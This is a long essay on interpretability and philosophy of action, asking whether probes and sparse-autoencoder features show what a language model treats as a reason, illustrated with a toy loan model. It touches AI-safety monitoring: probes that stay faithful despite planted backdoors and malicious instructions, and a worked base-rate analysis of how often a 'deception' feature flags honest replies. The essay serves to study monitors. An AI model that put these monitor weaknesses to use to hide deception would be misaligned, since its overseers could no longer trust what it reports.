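Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used these tags to read whole propositions from a model. They used probes to find names, countries, jobs and foods in the activations, then paired each country, job or food with a name by measuring how well their tags matched. The probes were trained on simple sentences but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. In tests where malicious instructions, a planted backdoor or gender bias led the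 model to answer wrongly, the decoded propositions were more faithful to the text than the answers. An interpreter who saw only those answers would have thought the model had misread the text.

The method still does not read full propositions. In these texts the person always lives in the country mentioned, so the method never detects the relation between the two. In a real loan file, Ana might have missed three payments, reported them, or made them for someone else, and matching tags would not distinguish these cases.

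Models also have several ways of working out which items belong together. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models on lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". To answer "Who loves pie?", a model can use the pair's position in the list, the word "pie" itself, or a direct pointer to "Ann". In a list of 20 groups, position worked well near the start and end but gave only an approximate location in the middle, where the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. A simulation that combined all three matched the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

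The place in the text where a feature is active can also be misleading. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters in a row. While the model was reading about one character, probes could recover that character's trait and, from largely separate directions, the previous character's trait. So a feature for missed payments that is active on Ben's part of the file might represent Ana's missed payments. Bogdan and Lindsey warn that automatic labelling may mislabel such features because it relies on the text immediately around where a feature is active.

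They then tested whether the model used these records of the previous character. In a list that included "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", changing the record of Alice on Bob's tokens affected the model's answer to who came after Alice, but had virtually no effect on whether it said that anyone in the list was tall. This is good evidence that an active feature is not sufficient, since the model had the information but used it for only some of the questions it was relevant to.

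Some sentences require a model to attach two facts to one word, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Most models Bogdan and Lindsey tested often mixed up who did what, but did far better when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. A bank whose files contain sentences like "Ana missed and Ben made the March payment" would be wise to test its model on them.

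This research answers the objection that networks can only hold unordered collections of concepts, but it also suggests that a proposition may not be stored in any one place. Ana's name and her record remain on separate tokens, and the model needs a further step to match them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), which used texts about objects in boxes, reports that the final token's activation in Llama-3.1-70B did not encode the overall state of the boxes. A thought log built only from that activation would therefore miss much of what the model could work out from the text.

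### Systems that behave alike for different reasons

The most serious problem for a purely behavioural version of the view is that two systems can behave the same way for different reasons. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. We can infer that a child who solves a problem thought about it, partly because we know that her brain is much like an adult's, but we have no such background knowledge about language models.

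Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, produced something similar in small networks trained to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. Some networks were trained on data in which any word could be A or B, and others on data in which each word appeared only as A or only as B. Both kinds scored almost perfectly on ordinary tests. When the researchers swapped the internal markers of the words' roles, 98% of answers changed in the networks trained on unrestricted words and almost none changed in the others. With a small vocabulary, the networks trained on restricted words also failed when the researchers reversed the words' roles, which suggests that they had learned which words go where instead of the rule.

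An interpretationist can accept this result. The networks would respond differently to reversed words, so their overall patterns of behaviour were never the same. The same argument applies to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but failed when nobody he could see knew the answer.

The reply fails if the behaviour is the same in every possible case. In a thought experiment, the bank runs its model on every possible file of up to a million words and stores the decisions in a table. A second machine looks up each new file and gives the stored answer. It resembles Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up its replies. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not Blockheads, since they produce text that was not in their training data, but the example only has to be possible. If behaviour alone determines what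 a system takes into account, the lookup machine takes Ana's missed payments into account just as the original model does, which is hard to believe of a machine that only matches her file to an entry in a table.

Lewis's version can distinguish the two machines because their internal workings differ, but it still has to explain which internal differences matter. The bank would need that explanation even for ordinary refusals. Suppose Ana has missed three payments and also forgot to sign the form, and the model would have refused her for either reason alone. The best interpretation of the model's behaviour will attribute both judgments to it, but won't show which one led to this refusal. To find out, someone has to examine how the model reached it.

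## The view that representing something is not yet treating it as a reason

Suppose researchers trace the model's refusal of Ana to her missed payments, not to the unsigned form. They have good evidence that a feature in the model represents missed payments, and the model approves her when they ablate that feature. Many philosophers would say the researchers still haven't shown that the model treated the missed payments as a reason to refuse her. A state can represent something and cause an effect without its content contributing to that effect. Even when the content does contribute, the model may not be treating it as a reason.

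### The soprano and the glass

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gives the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have meaning, but, as *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains, the glass would have broken just the same if the sounds had meant nothing.

The example is worrying because every part of a neural network seems to work like the glass. The toy loan model multiplies *r* by −1.5 whether *r* is about risk, missed payments or nothing at all. Larger networks do more arithmetic, but no step depends on what a number is about. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske, who describes a similar view of minds as the prevailing one among materialists. On that view, events may have meanings and effects, but the meanings don't help to explain the effects.

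Dretske's own answer relies on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates it with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is somebody's wiring of the thermostat, which is why the drop turns on the heater and not the washing machine. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* applies the distinction to a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

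Dretske thinks that when we ask for someone's reasons, we want a structuring cause. On his account, the content of a state explains its effect if the state gained control over behaviour because of what it indicated. In teleosemantic theories, a similar history determines what a state is about. Dretske also uses that history to explain why the state has its effect.

### Dretske's account applied to a trained network

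Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states the account as three conditions for an output to count as an action:

1. The system has internal states of some type that correlate with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of some type when it is in those states.
3. It learns to do so partly because of that correlation.

A bird that learns to eat red pellets meets all three. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. If the bird pecks at some and finds them palatable, a link forms between that state and pecking. The link would not have formed if the state had been unrelated to pellets, so what the state indicates helps to explain why the bird now pecks. By contrast, what singers meant by high notes does not help to explain why the glass breaks at them.

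Butlin argues that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets the conditions. During training, some pattern in the network comes to correlate with images of pandas. Training then preserves the weights that make this pattern raise the probability of the answer "panda", because those weights produce correct answers.

Gradient descent can set the loan model's weight *w*, which links *r* to the decision, just as it set the weight *u* on the word count. For applicants with an income value of 1, the margin is 2.0 − *wr*. If *w* starts at zero, the model gives all of them an 88% probability of repaying. If 12% of past borrowers with *r* = 1.6 defaulted, as the model already predicts, *w* stays near zero. If 60% defaulted, *w* rises to about 1.5, the value in the toy model. So *r* lowers the margin because past borrowers with high values of *r* defaulted more often.

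Dretske's account supports the face-value reading only for features whose influence on the output grew during training because they tracked what their labels name. The panda pattern is one such feature, and so is a risk feature in a network that learned from repayments. But if training kept a risk feature because it helped a chatbot write warning letters, and the feature also makes refusals more likely as a side effect, its content does not explain the refusals in Dretske's way. Nor does its content explain what happens when researchers add a large multiple of the feature's direction, if training never shaped the network's response.

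Ludwig, one of several critics of the account, argues that *r* acquires its content too late for that content to explain *r*'s link to the decision. While *w* was still rising, *r* correlated with default but did not yet have the function of indicating it. By the time it had that function, the link was already there. The past correlation explains the link, so mentioning the content adds nothing. Even if the content points us to the correlation, Ludwig sees no reason not to cite the correlation directly. This objection matters less for the bank than for a theory of the mind, since the past correlation would already show that the feature's influence has something to do with risk.

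*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a common complaint that Dretske explains why a type of state causes a type of behaviour, but not what the content does on a particular occasion. This complaint is more troublesome for the bank because the history of *w* is the same for every applicant, so it cannot show whether the feature had its usual kind of influence when the model refused Ana.

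Ludwig also points out that beliefs rarely have one characteristic effect. If I believe you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back or plan revenge, depending on what else I believe and want. A chatbot that represents missed payments might likewise refuse a loan, ask for bank statements or write a sympathetic letter. A trained link between one state and one output is a poor model of this flexibility.

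Butlin objects that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet's function is to classify images, but it pursues no goal, just as a heart has a function without being an agent. Butlin proposes that agency requires learning that is sensitive to what an output makes possible later, as reinforcement learning is. In one common method, a system adjusts its estimate of an action's value towards *R* + *γQ*, where *R* is the immediate reward, *Q* is the estimated value of the best next action, and *γ* is a discount for delay. Suppose a lending system gets no reward for requesting a payslip, but the payslip allows a decision with an estimated value of 10. If *γ* is 0.9, the estimated value of the request moves towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the system learns to request payslips because of the decisions they allow.

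On this view, a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent, because its outputs during training never affect its later inputs. A system that learned by reinforcement remains an agent after its developers freeze its weights, because its outputs still result from training in which earlier outputs affected later inputs. But even an agent can represent something, and behave accordingly, without acting for that reason.

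### The climber who lets go

Davidson's best-known example of this comes from a 1973 essay on the freedom to act, collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows that loosening his hold would achieve this, and the thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken and the other man falls. His belief and desire favour letting go, and they cause it, but he never chose to let go and didn't do so intentionally.

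Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Some chains are deviant because of what happens outside the agent. In a case Davidson borrows from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The climber's case is harder because everything odd about it happens inside him. Davidson considers requiring that the belief and desire first make the climber want to loosen his hold, but this new want could unnerve him too. Davidson despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action for the agent to have acted on them.

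The climber differs from the soprano because the content of his thought affects what happens. A thought about lunch would not have made his hands slacken. Brewer takes the example to show that acting for a reason requires more than a belief or desire that causes the action and makes it reasonable.

A network could be in the climber's position. Language models rescale their activations between steps so that their size stays within limits. Imagine a loan model that rescales the pair (*a*, *r*) to length one and then looks only at income:

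margin = *a* / √(*a*² + *r*²) − 0.6

Here *r* accurately measures risk relative to an average applicant, so a negative value means that someone is safer than average. An applicant with *a* = 1 and *r* = 0 has a margin of 0.4, so the model approves her. If her risk rises to 1.6, the margin drops to about −0.07 and the model refuses her. The decision flips when *r* passes 1.33, the same threshold as in the original toy model at this income.

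This model refuses the risky applicant because her risk value is so large that rescaling the activation leaves too little of her income value. Any other value of the same size would have had the same effect, including evidence in her favour. An exceptionally safe applicant with *r* = −1.6 has the same margin of −0.07, so the model refuses her too.

Dretske's account may not count this route as deviant. If training had enlarged *r* because crowding out income helped prevent bad loans, then what *r* indicates would be part of why *r* leads to refusals. Training would have produced a strange way of turning down risky applicants, but the model would still be unable to treat safety as a point in anyone's favour.

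*On deviant causal chains* argues that we don't need a general criterion for telling deviant chains from ordinary ones. That seems right for the climber, since everyone can see what went wrong. It helps less with networks, because nobody can judge a case by intuition until someone has worked out how the network reached its output.

### Taking a fact to count in favour

Dretske compares the thermostat with a duke who stands up because the queen has entered the room. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* objects that "because" means different things in the two cases. It points out that in Dutch the conjunction *doordat* suits the thermostat and *aangezien* suits the duke, because *aangezien* suggests someone who considers what to do. The existence of two words is evidence that speakers distinguish reasons from causes, but it doesn't prove that reasons aren't causes, since a reason could be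 a special kind of cause.

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, makes a similar distinction in English. In these terms, the loan officer's tiredness was a reason why she refused, but not a reason for which she refused. There are reasons why robots behave as they do, because their programming and surroundings supply structuring and triggering causes. The open question, for Sandis, is whether robots can act in the light of considerations they take to favour what they do.

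The word "favour" comes from a standard account of what reasons are. *Reasons for Action*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes T. M. Scanlon's phrase for a normative reason, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in some way. It contrasts this with a motivating reason, which is a reason for which someone actually acts. A review of Scanlon's work in The New York Review of Books gives the example of a driver who is about to hit a pedestrian. The danger is a reason to turn the wheel whether or not the driver turns it, but it helps explain the turn only if the driver recognises the reason and acts on that recognition.

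On demanding accounts, part of acting for a reason is taking it to count in favour of the action. Singh defends such an account in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*. The agent can be wrong about what counts in favour. In an example from Gibbard, a woman takes up smoking because it would freak out her parents. That can be her reason even if it is no reason to smoke. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* contrasts such cases with intelligent but unreflective behaviour, which is done for good reasons that the agent may not know they have.

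In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models fail a demanding standard, that of evaluating reasons as reasons. A model may write several explanations of a problem and pick the most frequent, but Keshet regards this as statistical selection. Part of the argument depends on the claim that models learn to predict the next token of existing text, without sampling from their own outputs. This is not true of models that go through reinforcement learning, which respond to prompts during training and are adjusted according to how well they do. The rest of the argument draws a conclusion about reasons from a description of the mechanism. Similar reasoning would show that no human deliberates, because every human decision could be described as nerve cells firing. Keshet still needs to show why this mechanism rules out recognising reasons.

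Undemanding accounts do not require explicit recognition. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder point out that deliberating is something we do for reasons. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, that deliberation would require an earlier one, and so on without end. So at some point people must respond to reasons without first deliberating about them. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. On her reading, Huck responds to Jim's humanity, which is a good reason to help him, although Huck would never describe it as one.

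The regress shows that prior deliberation can't be required, but it does not rule out every demanding account of treating a fact as a reason. Taking a fact to count in favour of something might be a state a person is in rather than a further act. A driver can swerve to avoid pedestrians without saying anything to herself about them.

Philosophers have recently had the same dispute about animals. Hanjo Glock argues that animals can act for reasons. Maria Alvarez replies that acting for a reason means appreciating a fact, and that most animals cannot do so because facts have the structure of propositions. Defenders of animals answer that a reason could be a situation, which an animal can respond to without having a proposition in mind. They also cite evidence that some animals give up a conclusion when something undermines their grounds for it. This second answer is useful for networks because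 it identifies behaviour that a mere push in one direction would not produce.

AI researchers have mostly favoured undemanding standards for agency. *Agency from a causal perspective* treats doing things for reasons as adapting one's behaviour. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees, such as representing the environment, assigning expected values to possible behaviours and learning from mistakes. They see little reason to deny some agency to a sponge larva that swims towards light, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, sets a higher standard, but one that machines could still meet. On this account, systems that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

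### A working test for weighing

The bank doesn't have to settle this dispute before it examines a refusal. It can ask whether risk functions in the model as a consideration functions for someone who weighs it. The cases above suggest a test with four parts:

1. Direction. The influence runs the way the content favours, given the lender's aim. More risk should count against a loan from a bank that wants its money back, and less risk should count for it.
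2. Strength. A large risk has more influence than a small one.
3. Outweighing and cancelling. Enough evidence on the other side can win, and the influence disappears if the lender learns that the risk is not real or no longer matters.
4. Ordinary running. The feature has this influence at the values it normally takes, on files like those the bank receives, and not only when researchers force it to an extreme.

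The climber fails the third part. If he were weighing the danger to himself, the thought that his companion would die should make him hold on, but it could instead unnerve him further. The officer who thinks of her own divorce also fails it, because she overlooks the guarantor who would have resolved her worry.

A consideration can pass the test without deciding the outcome. A lender can count a small risk against an applicant and still approve her, so researchers should measure changes in the margin between the options as well as reversals of the decision.

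The table applies the test to the original toy loan model and the one that rescales its activations. Both start from an applicant with *a* = 1 and *r* = 1.6, where *r* accurately measures her risk. In the last row, a guarantor promises to repay the whole loan if she doesn't. The toy model has no term for guarantors. The rescaling model records the guarantor as a third number, 1.6, which takes up space in the activation but has no other effect.

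| Change to the file | Toy loan model | Rescaling model |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.4, refuses | −0.07, refuses |
| Risk rises to 2.0 | −1.0, refuses | −0.15, refuses |
| Risk falls to 0.1 | 1.85, approves | 0.40, approves |
| She is unusually safe, with *r* = −1.6 | 4.4, approves | −0.07, refuses |
| Income rises to *a* = 2 | 0.4, approves | 0.18, approves |
| A guarantor covers the whole loan | −0.4, refuses | −0.20, refuses |

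The toy model passes the tests of direction and strength, and a high enough income outweighs the risk. It also passes the test of ordinary running, since *r* affects the result at the value it takes from the file. The rescaling model looks just as good if researchers try only the second, third and fifth rows. But it fails the test of direction because it treats unusual safety like unusual risk, so the guarantor counts against the applicant.

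Both models fail part of the third requirement. If the bank learns that a bad record belongs to someone else with the same name, *r* falls because it measures her actual risk, and its influence falls too. But if someone guarantees her loan, the bank no longer has a reason to care about her own risk of default, even though that risk hasn't changed. The toy model still subtracts 2.4 from her margin.

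The word-counting version of the toy model fails even on the first kind of correction. Suppose "default" appears twice in an applicant's file, and a clerk adds a note saying that the default belongs to another customer. The note should clear the applicant, but it adds a third "default", so *r* rises from 1.6 to 2.4 and the margin falls from −0.4 to −1.6.

Replacing −1.5*r* with −1.5*r*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the share of the loan that a guarantor covers, would let the toy model handle guarantors. With full cover, the risk term disappears and the margin rises to 2.0. The formula would then pass all four parts of the test for the facts it covers, although nobody would suppose that it recognises anything as a reason. The test therefore cannot show that a model acts for reasons, on a demanding account of what that involves. On an undemanding account, the formula does weigh risk in a very limited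 way, much as Chai and Railton's vacuum cleaner has a little agency. To pass, a language model would have to handle far more varied files, including some where a risk is cancelled in a way its developers never listed.

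## How accurate feature labels are

The test for weighing assumes that *r* measures risk. A researcher studying a real model starts with only a label, usually written by another language model. The label must correctly describe when the feature is active before anyone can use it to explain a refusal.

### How automatic labelling works

A large SAE has too many features for people to study one by one, so language models label most of them. The usual procedure has three steps.

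1. Collect. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, perhaps two million tokens, and keep the passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Propose. They show these passages to a language model called the explainer and ask what the passages have in common. Its answer, often only a few words long, becomes the label.
3. Score. They give the label and some new passages to another model, the scorer, which predicts where the feature is active. The label's score measures how well the predictions match the real activations.

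van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four ways of scoring. In simulation, the scorer predicts the feature's value on every token. In detection, it sorts whole passages into active and inactive. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. Purity scoring grades how well ordinary passages fit the label, then checks whether the feature's highest values fall on the best matches.

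### Why broad labels score well

A label can be inaccurate because it has low precision or low recall. Precision is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of passages activating the feature that fit the label. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high score for this feature despite its poor precision. Every passage that activates the feature contains the word, so recall is perfect, but most uses of "stop" leave the feature inactive.

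Because of how test passages are chosen, optimising an explainer for high scores favours broad labels. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that an influential early score used only ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a feature responds to phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop", but not to other uses of "stop". The label "stop" would predict the top five correctly and fail only if a random passage contained one of those other uses. If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of finding at least one among five is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. A label that is too narrow, such as "don't stop", would lose points if "can't stop" appeared among the top five.

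*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to the ones that activate it. The paper compares new texts with the original examples without using labels, so a bad label cannot lower the result, and low sensitivity is a fault in the feature itself.

### A "deception" feature and the base rate

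Someone monitoring a chatbot uses labels in the opposite direction, inferring that a reply is deceptive because a feature labelled "deception" is active. Here, precision is the share of replies activating the feature that are deceptive, and recall is the share of deceptive replies that activate it.

Suppose a "deception" feature is active on 90% of deceptive replies and 2% of honest ones, and one reply in 200 is deceptive. In 10,000 replies, the numbers would be:

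| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Feature inactive | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 244 flagged replies (18%) are deceptive. In a test with equal numbers of deceptive and honest replies, 98% of the flagged replies would be deceptive. For at least half of the flagged replies to be deceptive in ordinary use, the feature would have to be active on no more than 0.45% of honest replies.

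The feature classifies 98% of the replies correctly, but a feature that was never active would classify 99.5% correctly. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead in this way because SAE features are inactive most of the time. The paper uses the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. This feature's F1 score is about 0.31 out of 1.

An active feature is useful evidence, since it raises the probability of deception from 0.5% to 18%. It is stronger evidence when investigators already suspect a reply. The false alarms don't show that the feature represents something other than deception, as Papineau's example of jumpy vervet monkeys illustrates. But a researcher who labels the feature from the passages that activate it most strongly may never see the false alarms, because many of them could be weak activations. The example also assumes that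 the feature responds to deceptive replies, but it might instead respond to stories about liars.

### Errors in published labels

In an early audit, Huang and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, and tested each on sentences that fitted the label and sentences on which the neuron was active. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. Within this group, labels with higher scores were no more accurate. These figures come from old models and are weak evidence about the error rate of current labels, but they show that labels with high scores could still be quite inaccurate.

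Tian and colleagues tested SAE features by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, having it write ten similar ones, and counting how many of those activated the feature. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features they tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. Human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The true proportion of well-labelled features that fail on at least half of the new texts may be higher than 6%, because the researchers had already excluded about four-fifths of their sample, including features that were rarely active.

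Absorption is one known cause of such gaps. A general mathematics feature may stay inactive on a passage about algebra because a narrower algebra feature is active instead. Similarly, a "missed payments" feature might be inactive on a file about missed mortgage payments even though the model has encoded that information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore warns against treating an inactive feature as evidence that the information is absent.

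Newer explainer models also write plausible but inaccurate labels. GPT-5 labelled one feature in Llama-3.1-8B as third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s". *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate the feature. The feature responds to "Hates" in film titles, and a list of such titles raised its activation to 12.44, about four times the highest value on record. GPT-5's label correctly described the examples that activated the feature, but it was far too broad.

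He and colleagues also had a model write texts from each label and measured how reliably the texts activated the feature. Across two layers in each of three models, success rates ranged from 16% to 38% for the standard labels on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. Labels written by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, at 19% to 56%.

An accurate label may also fit many other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand and found that 82% shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" belonged to 101 features across 18 layers. The most common labels in this collection mostly concern grammar, so a broader collection might have fewer duplicates. Still, a report that a model's "loan risk feature" was active could be ambiguous, because several features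 might share that label.

For some features, no short label would be accurate. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers sort the 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. By their judgements, 45–51% of the features were well explained, 43–46% were noise, meaning that the activating passages had no discernible pattern in common, and 5–9% had a pattern that the explainers had missed. These proportions are rough, because each researcher examined only about 100 features and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Agreement was poor when the team checked a sample. But if the proportions are even approximately right, the SAE causes many more failures than the explainers do.

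### How much a label's score is worth

Scores catch some of these problems but miss many. When Kim and colleagues sorted features by score alone, 58% of the noisy features in the sample they checked were classed as well explained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, labels for these models' features scored about as well as labels for trained models' features.

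In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found a flaw in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. The software that built them marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks, given the number to expect in inactive passages, was right 97% of the time with both kinds of passage weighted equally. Language models that read the label were right 84% of the time. They don't seem to have exploited the flaw, since removing it didn't change the results of the one scorer Chen retested. But 84% is weak evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label does better. In a test without such clues, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones. The labels therefore did contain information, though less than the headline scores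 suggest.

A single feature's score can also depend on which passages happen to be sampled. Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the labelling and scoring with different random samples of passages. Average scores barely changed, but for three of the four methods, the ten best-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. A bank that cites one feature in a refusal needs to know how accurate that feature's label is, so a good average for the whole SAE is little help.

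The best labels can let people predict when a feature will be active. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for features in a medical retrieval model and predicted whether those features would be active on new passages. Their combined predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages, with no false alarms. The test was easier than ordinary use because the features came from the 60 with the highest scores, and half of the passages were ones where the feature was active.

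### Do "reasoning" features track reasoning?

Labels such as "reflection" and "reasoning" are harder to check than "plural nouns", and they matter more for claims about what a model considered. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, published at the ICML conference as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

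1. Specificity. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. No spurious correlation. It is not active on text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning, such as "therefore".
3. Invariance. It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

Researchers tested 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. In each, they selected the 100 features that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. This is a common way to find reasoning features, but it tests only the first criterion.

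They tested the second by taking the words that most strongly activated each candidate feature and inserting a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became significantly more active, but this includes small effects. In the 14 configurations reported in most detail, the effect was large for 23% to 66% of candidates. The researchers also tried several ways of inserting words and counted only the strongest result for each candidate, which makes a positive result more likely.

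They then examined 248 of the features that had passed. For each one, they used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what the feature detected and to try to produce two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained no reasoning but raised the feature above half of its highest value on the original reasoning passages. The second was a faithful paraphrase of reasoning that reduced the feature to under 5% of that value. Many features responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". None of the 248 met all three criteria.

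This standard is demanding because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and the procedure did not measure how common such texts are. A smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast would fail a similar test, even though it is good at detecting fires. The result is therefore strong evidence against calling these features representations of reasoning, but it doesn't show that they are useless for detecting it. Ma and colleagues add that a model's reasoning might be spread across many features, which their tests of single features would miss.

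They also explain why an SAE might favour a word such as "wait" over reasoning itself. Suppose "wait" has its own direction, while the rest of the activity during reasoning varies with the problem and is spread over many directions. If the directions are perpendicular and the SAE's training penalty is *λ* times the total amount of the features used, an activation that extends a distance *x* along a direction is best rebuilt with

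amount kept = max(|*x*| − *λ*/2, 0).

Suppose *λ* is 0.4, which makes the cutoff 0.2. If the "wait" part of the activation has length 1, the SAE keeps 0.8 of it. Suppose the rest also has a total length of 1 but is spread evenly over 100 directions, with 0.1 along each. Each amount is below the cutoff, so the SAE keeps none of the rest, even though it is as large in total as the "wait" part. Real SAEs learn their directions during training, so this idealised calculation gives a reason to expect such a loss but doesn't prove that it happens in every SAE.

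### Why amplifying these features can still raise scores

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (AAAI, 2026), Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten words that the model uses when it reasons and ranked features by their activity around those words. From the top 200, they hand-picked 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

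Amplifying one of these features raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more correct answers. Six other reported features raised it to between 56.7% and 60%, or one to two more correct answers. The researchers had chosen most of these features because they did best on another mathematics test. The feature with the largest AIME gain added only 1.8 points on that test and 3 points on a set of hard science questions.

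The two papers can both be right, because they test different things. Ma and colleagues test what activates a feature, while Galichin and colleagues' benchmark results show the effect of amplifying one. Ma and colleagues suggest that amplifying a feature for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often. A model that has learned to check its work after that word would then do more real checking and get more answers right, though the feature would only have prompted the checking.

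That explanation doesn't fit every detail. Most of the amplified features made the model reason longer, as expected if it were checking more, but the one with the largest gain made its reasoning slightly shorter. Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in the base model, before its training on reasoning. They found none at first, and only 4% after adapting the SAE to reasoning texts. Using both the reasoning model and the reasoning texts, they found 51–60%. If the features simply detected words like "wait", more of them should have appeared when the base model read those words. They may instead relate to how the trained model uses such words in its own reasoning.

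Ma and colleagues tested the same SAE, and none of the 40 features they examined closely met their criteria. But they selected candidates by a different method, so their results may not apply to the 46 features. They also amplified three features in a different model, Gemma 3 12B. Its AIME score stayed the same with one feature and fell with the other two. One of the three cut its score on the science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%.

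To help settle this, researchers could test Galichin and colleagues' 46 features with the word insertions and paraphrases. They could also make the model write "wait" as often as it does when the feature is amplified, but without manipulating the feature, and see whether its scores rise as much. Until then, a label such as "language the model uses when it reconsiders" has better support than "reflection".

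### What better labelling can repair

Harder tests can correct labels that are too broad. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test labels on sentences that closely resemble those that activate the feature but do not activate it themselves. McCann proposes checking whether a label helps readers tell passages that activate its feature from passages that activate the most similar features. If a label fit two features equally well, readers would do no better than chance. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider such tests stronger evidence than predicting a feature's activity on ordinary new passages, and they consider a label weakly supported if its only evidence is selected examples.

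He and colleagues build this kind of testing into an explainer's training. Their explainer proposes several labels for a feature, another model writes texts from each, and training favours the labels whose texts activate the feature most. One feature's label began as naval ships and their specifications, and none of the texts written from it activated the feature. After two rounds of training, the label referred to the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and every text written from it activated the feature. Training this way discourages labels that are too broad but does little to discourage ones that are too narrow. For example, if a feature activates on "Hates" in any sentence, texts written from the label "film titles containing 'Hates'" would still activate it.

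Harder tests of the bank's word-counting model would probably show that its "loan risk" feature should be labelled "appearances of the word 'default'" instead. That label would be more accurate, but the bank could not use it to justify refusing a loan.

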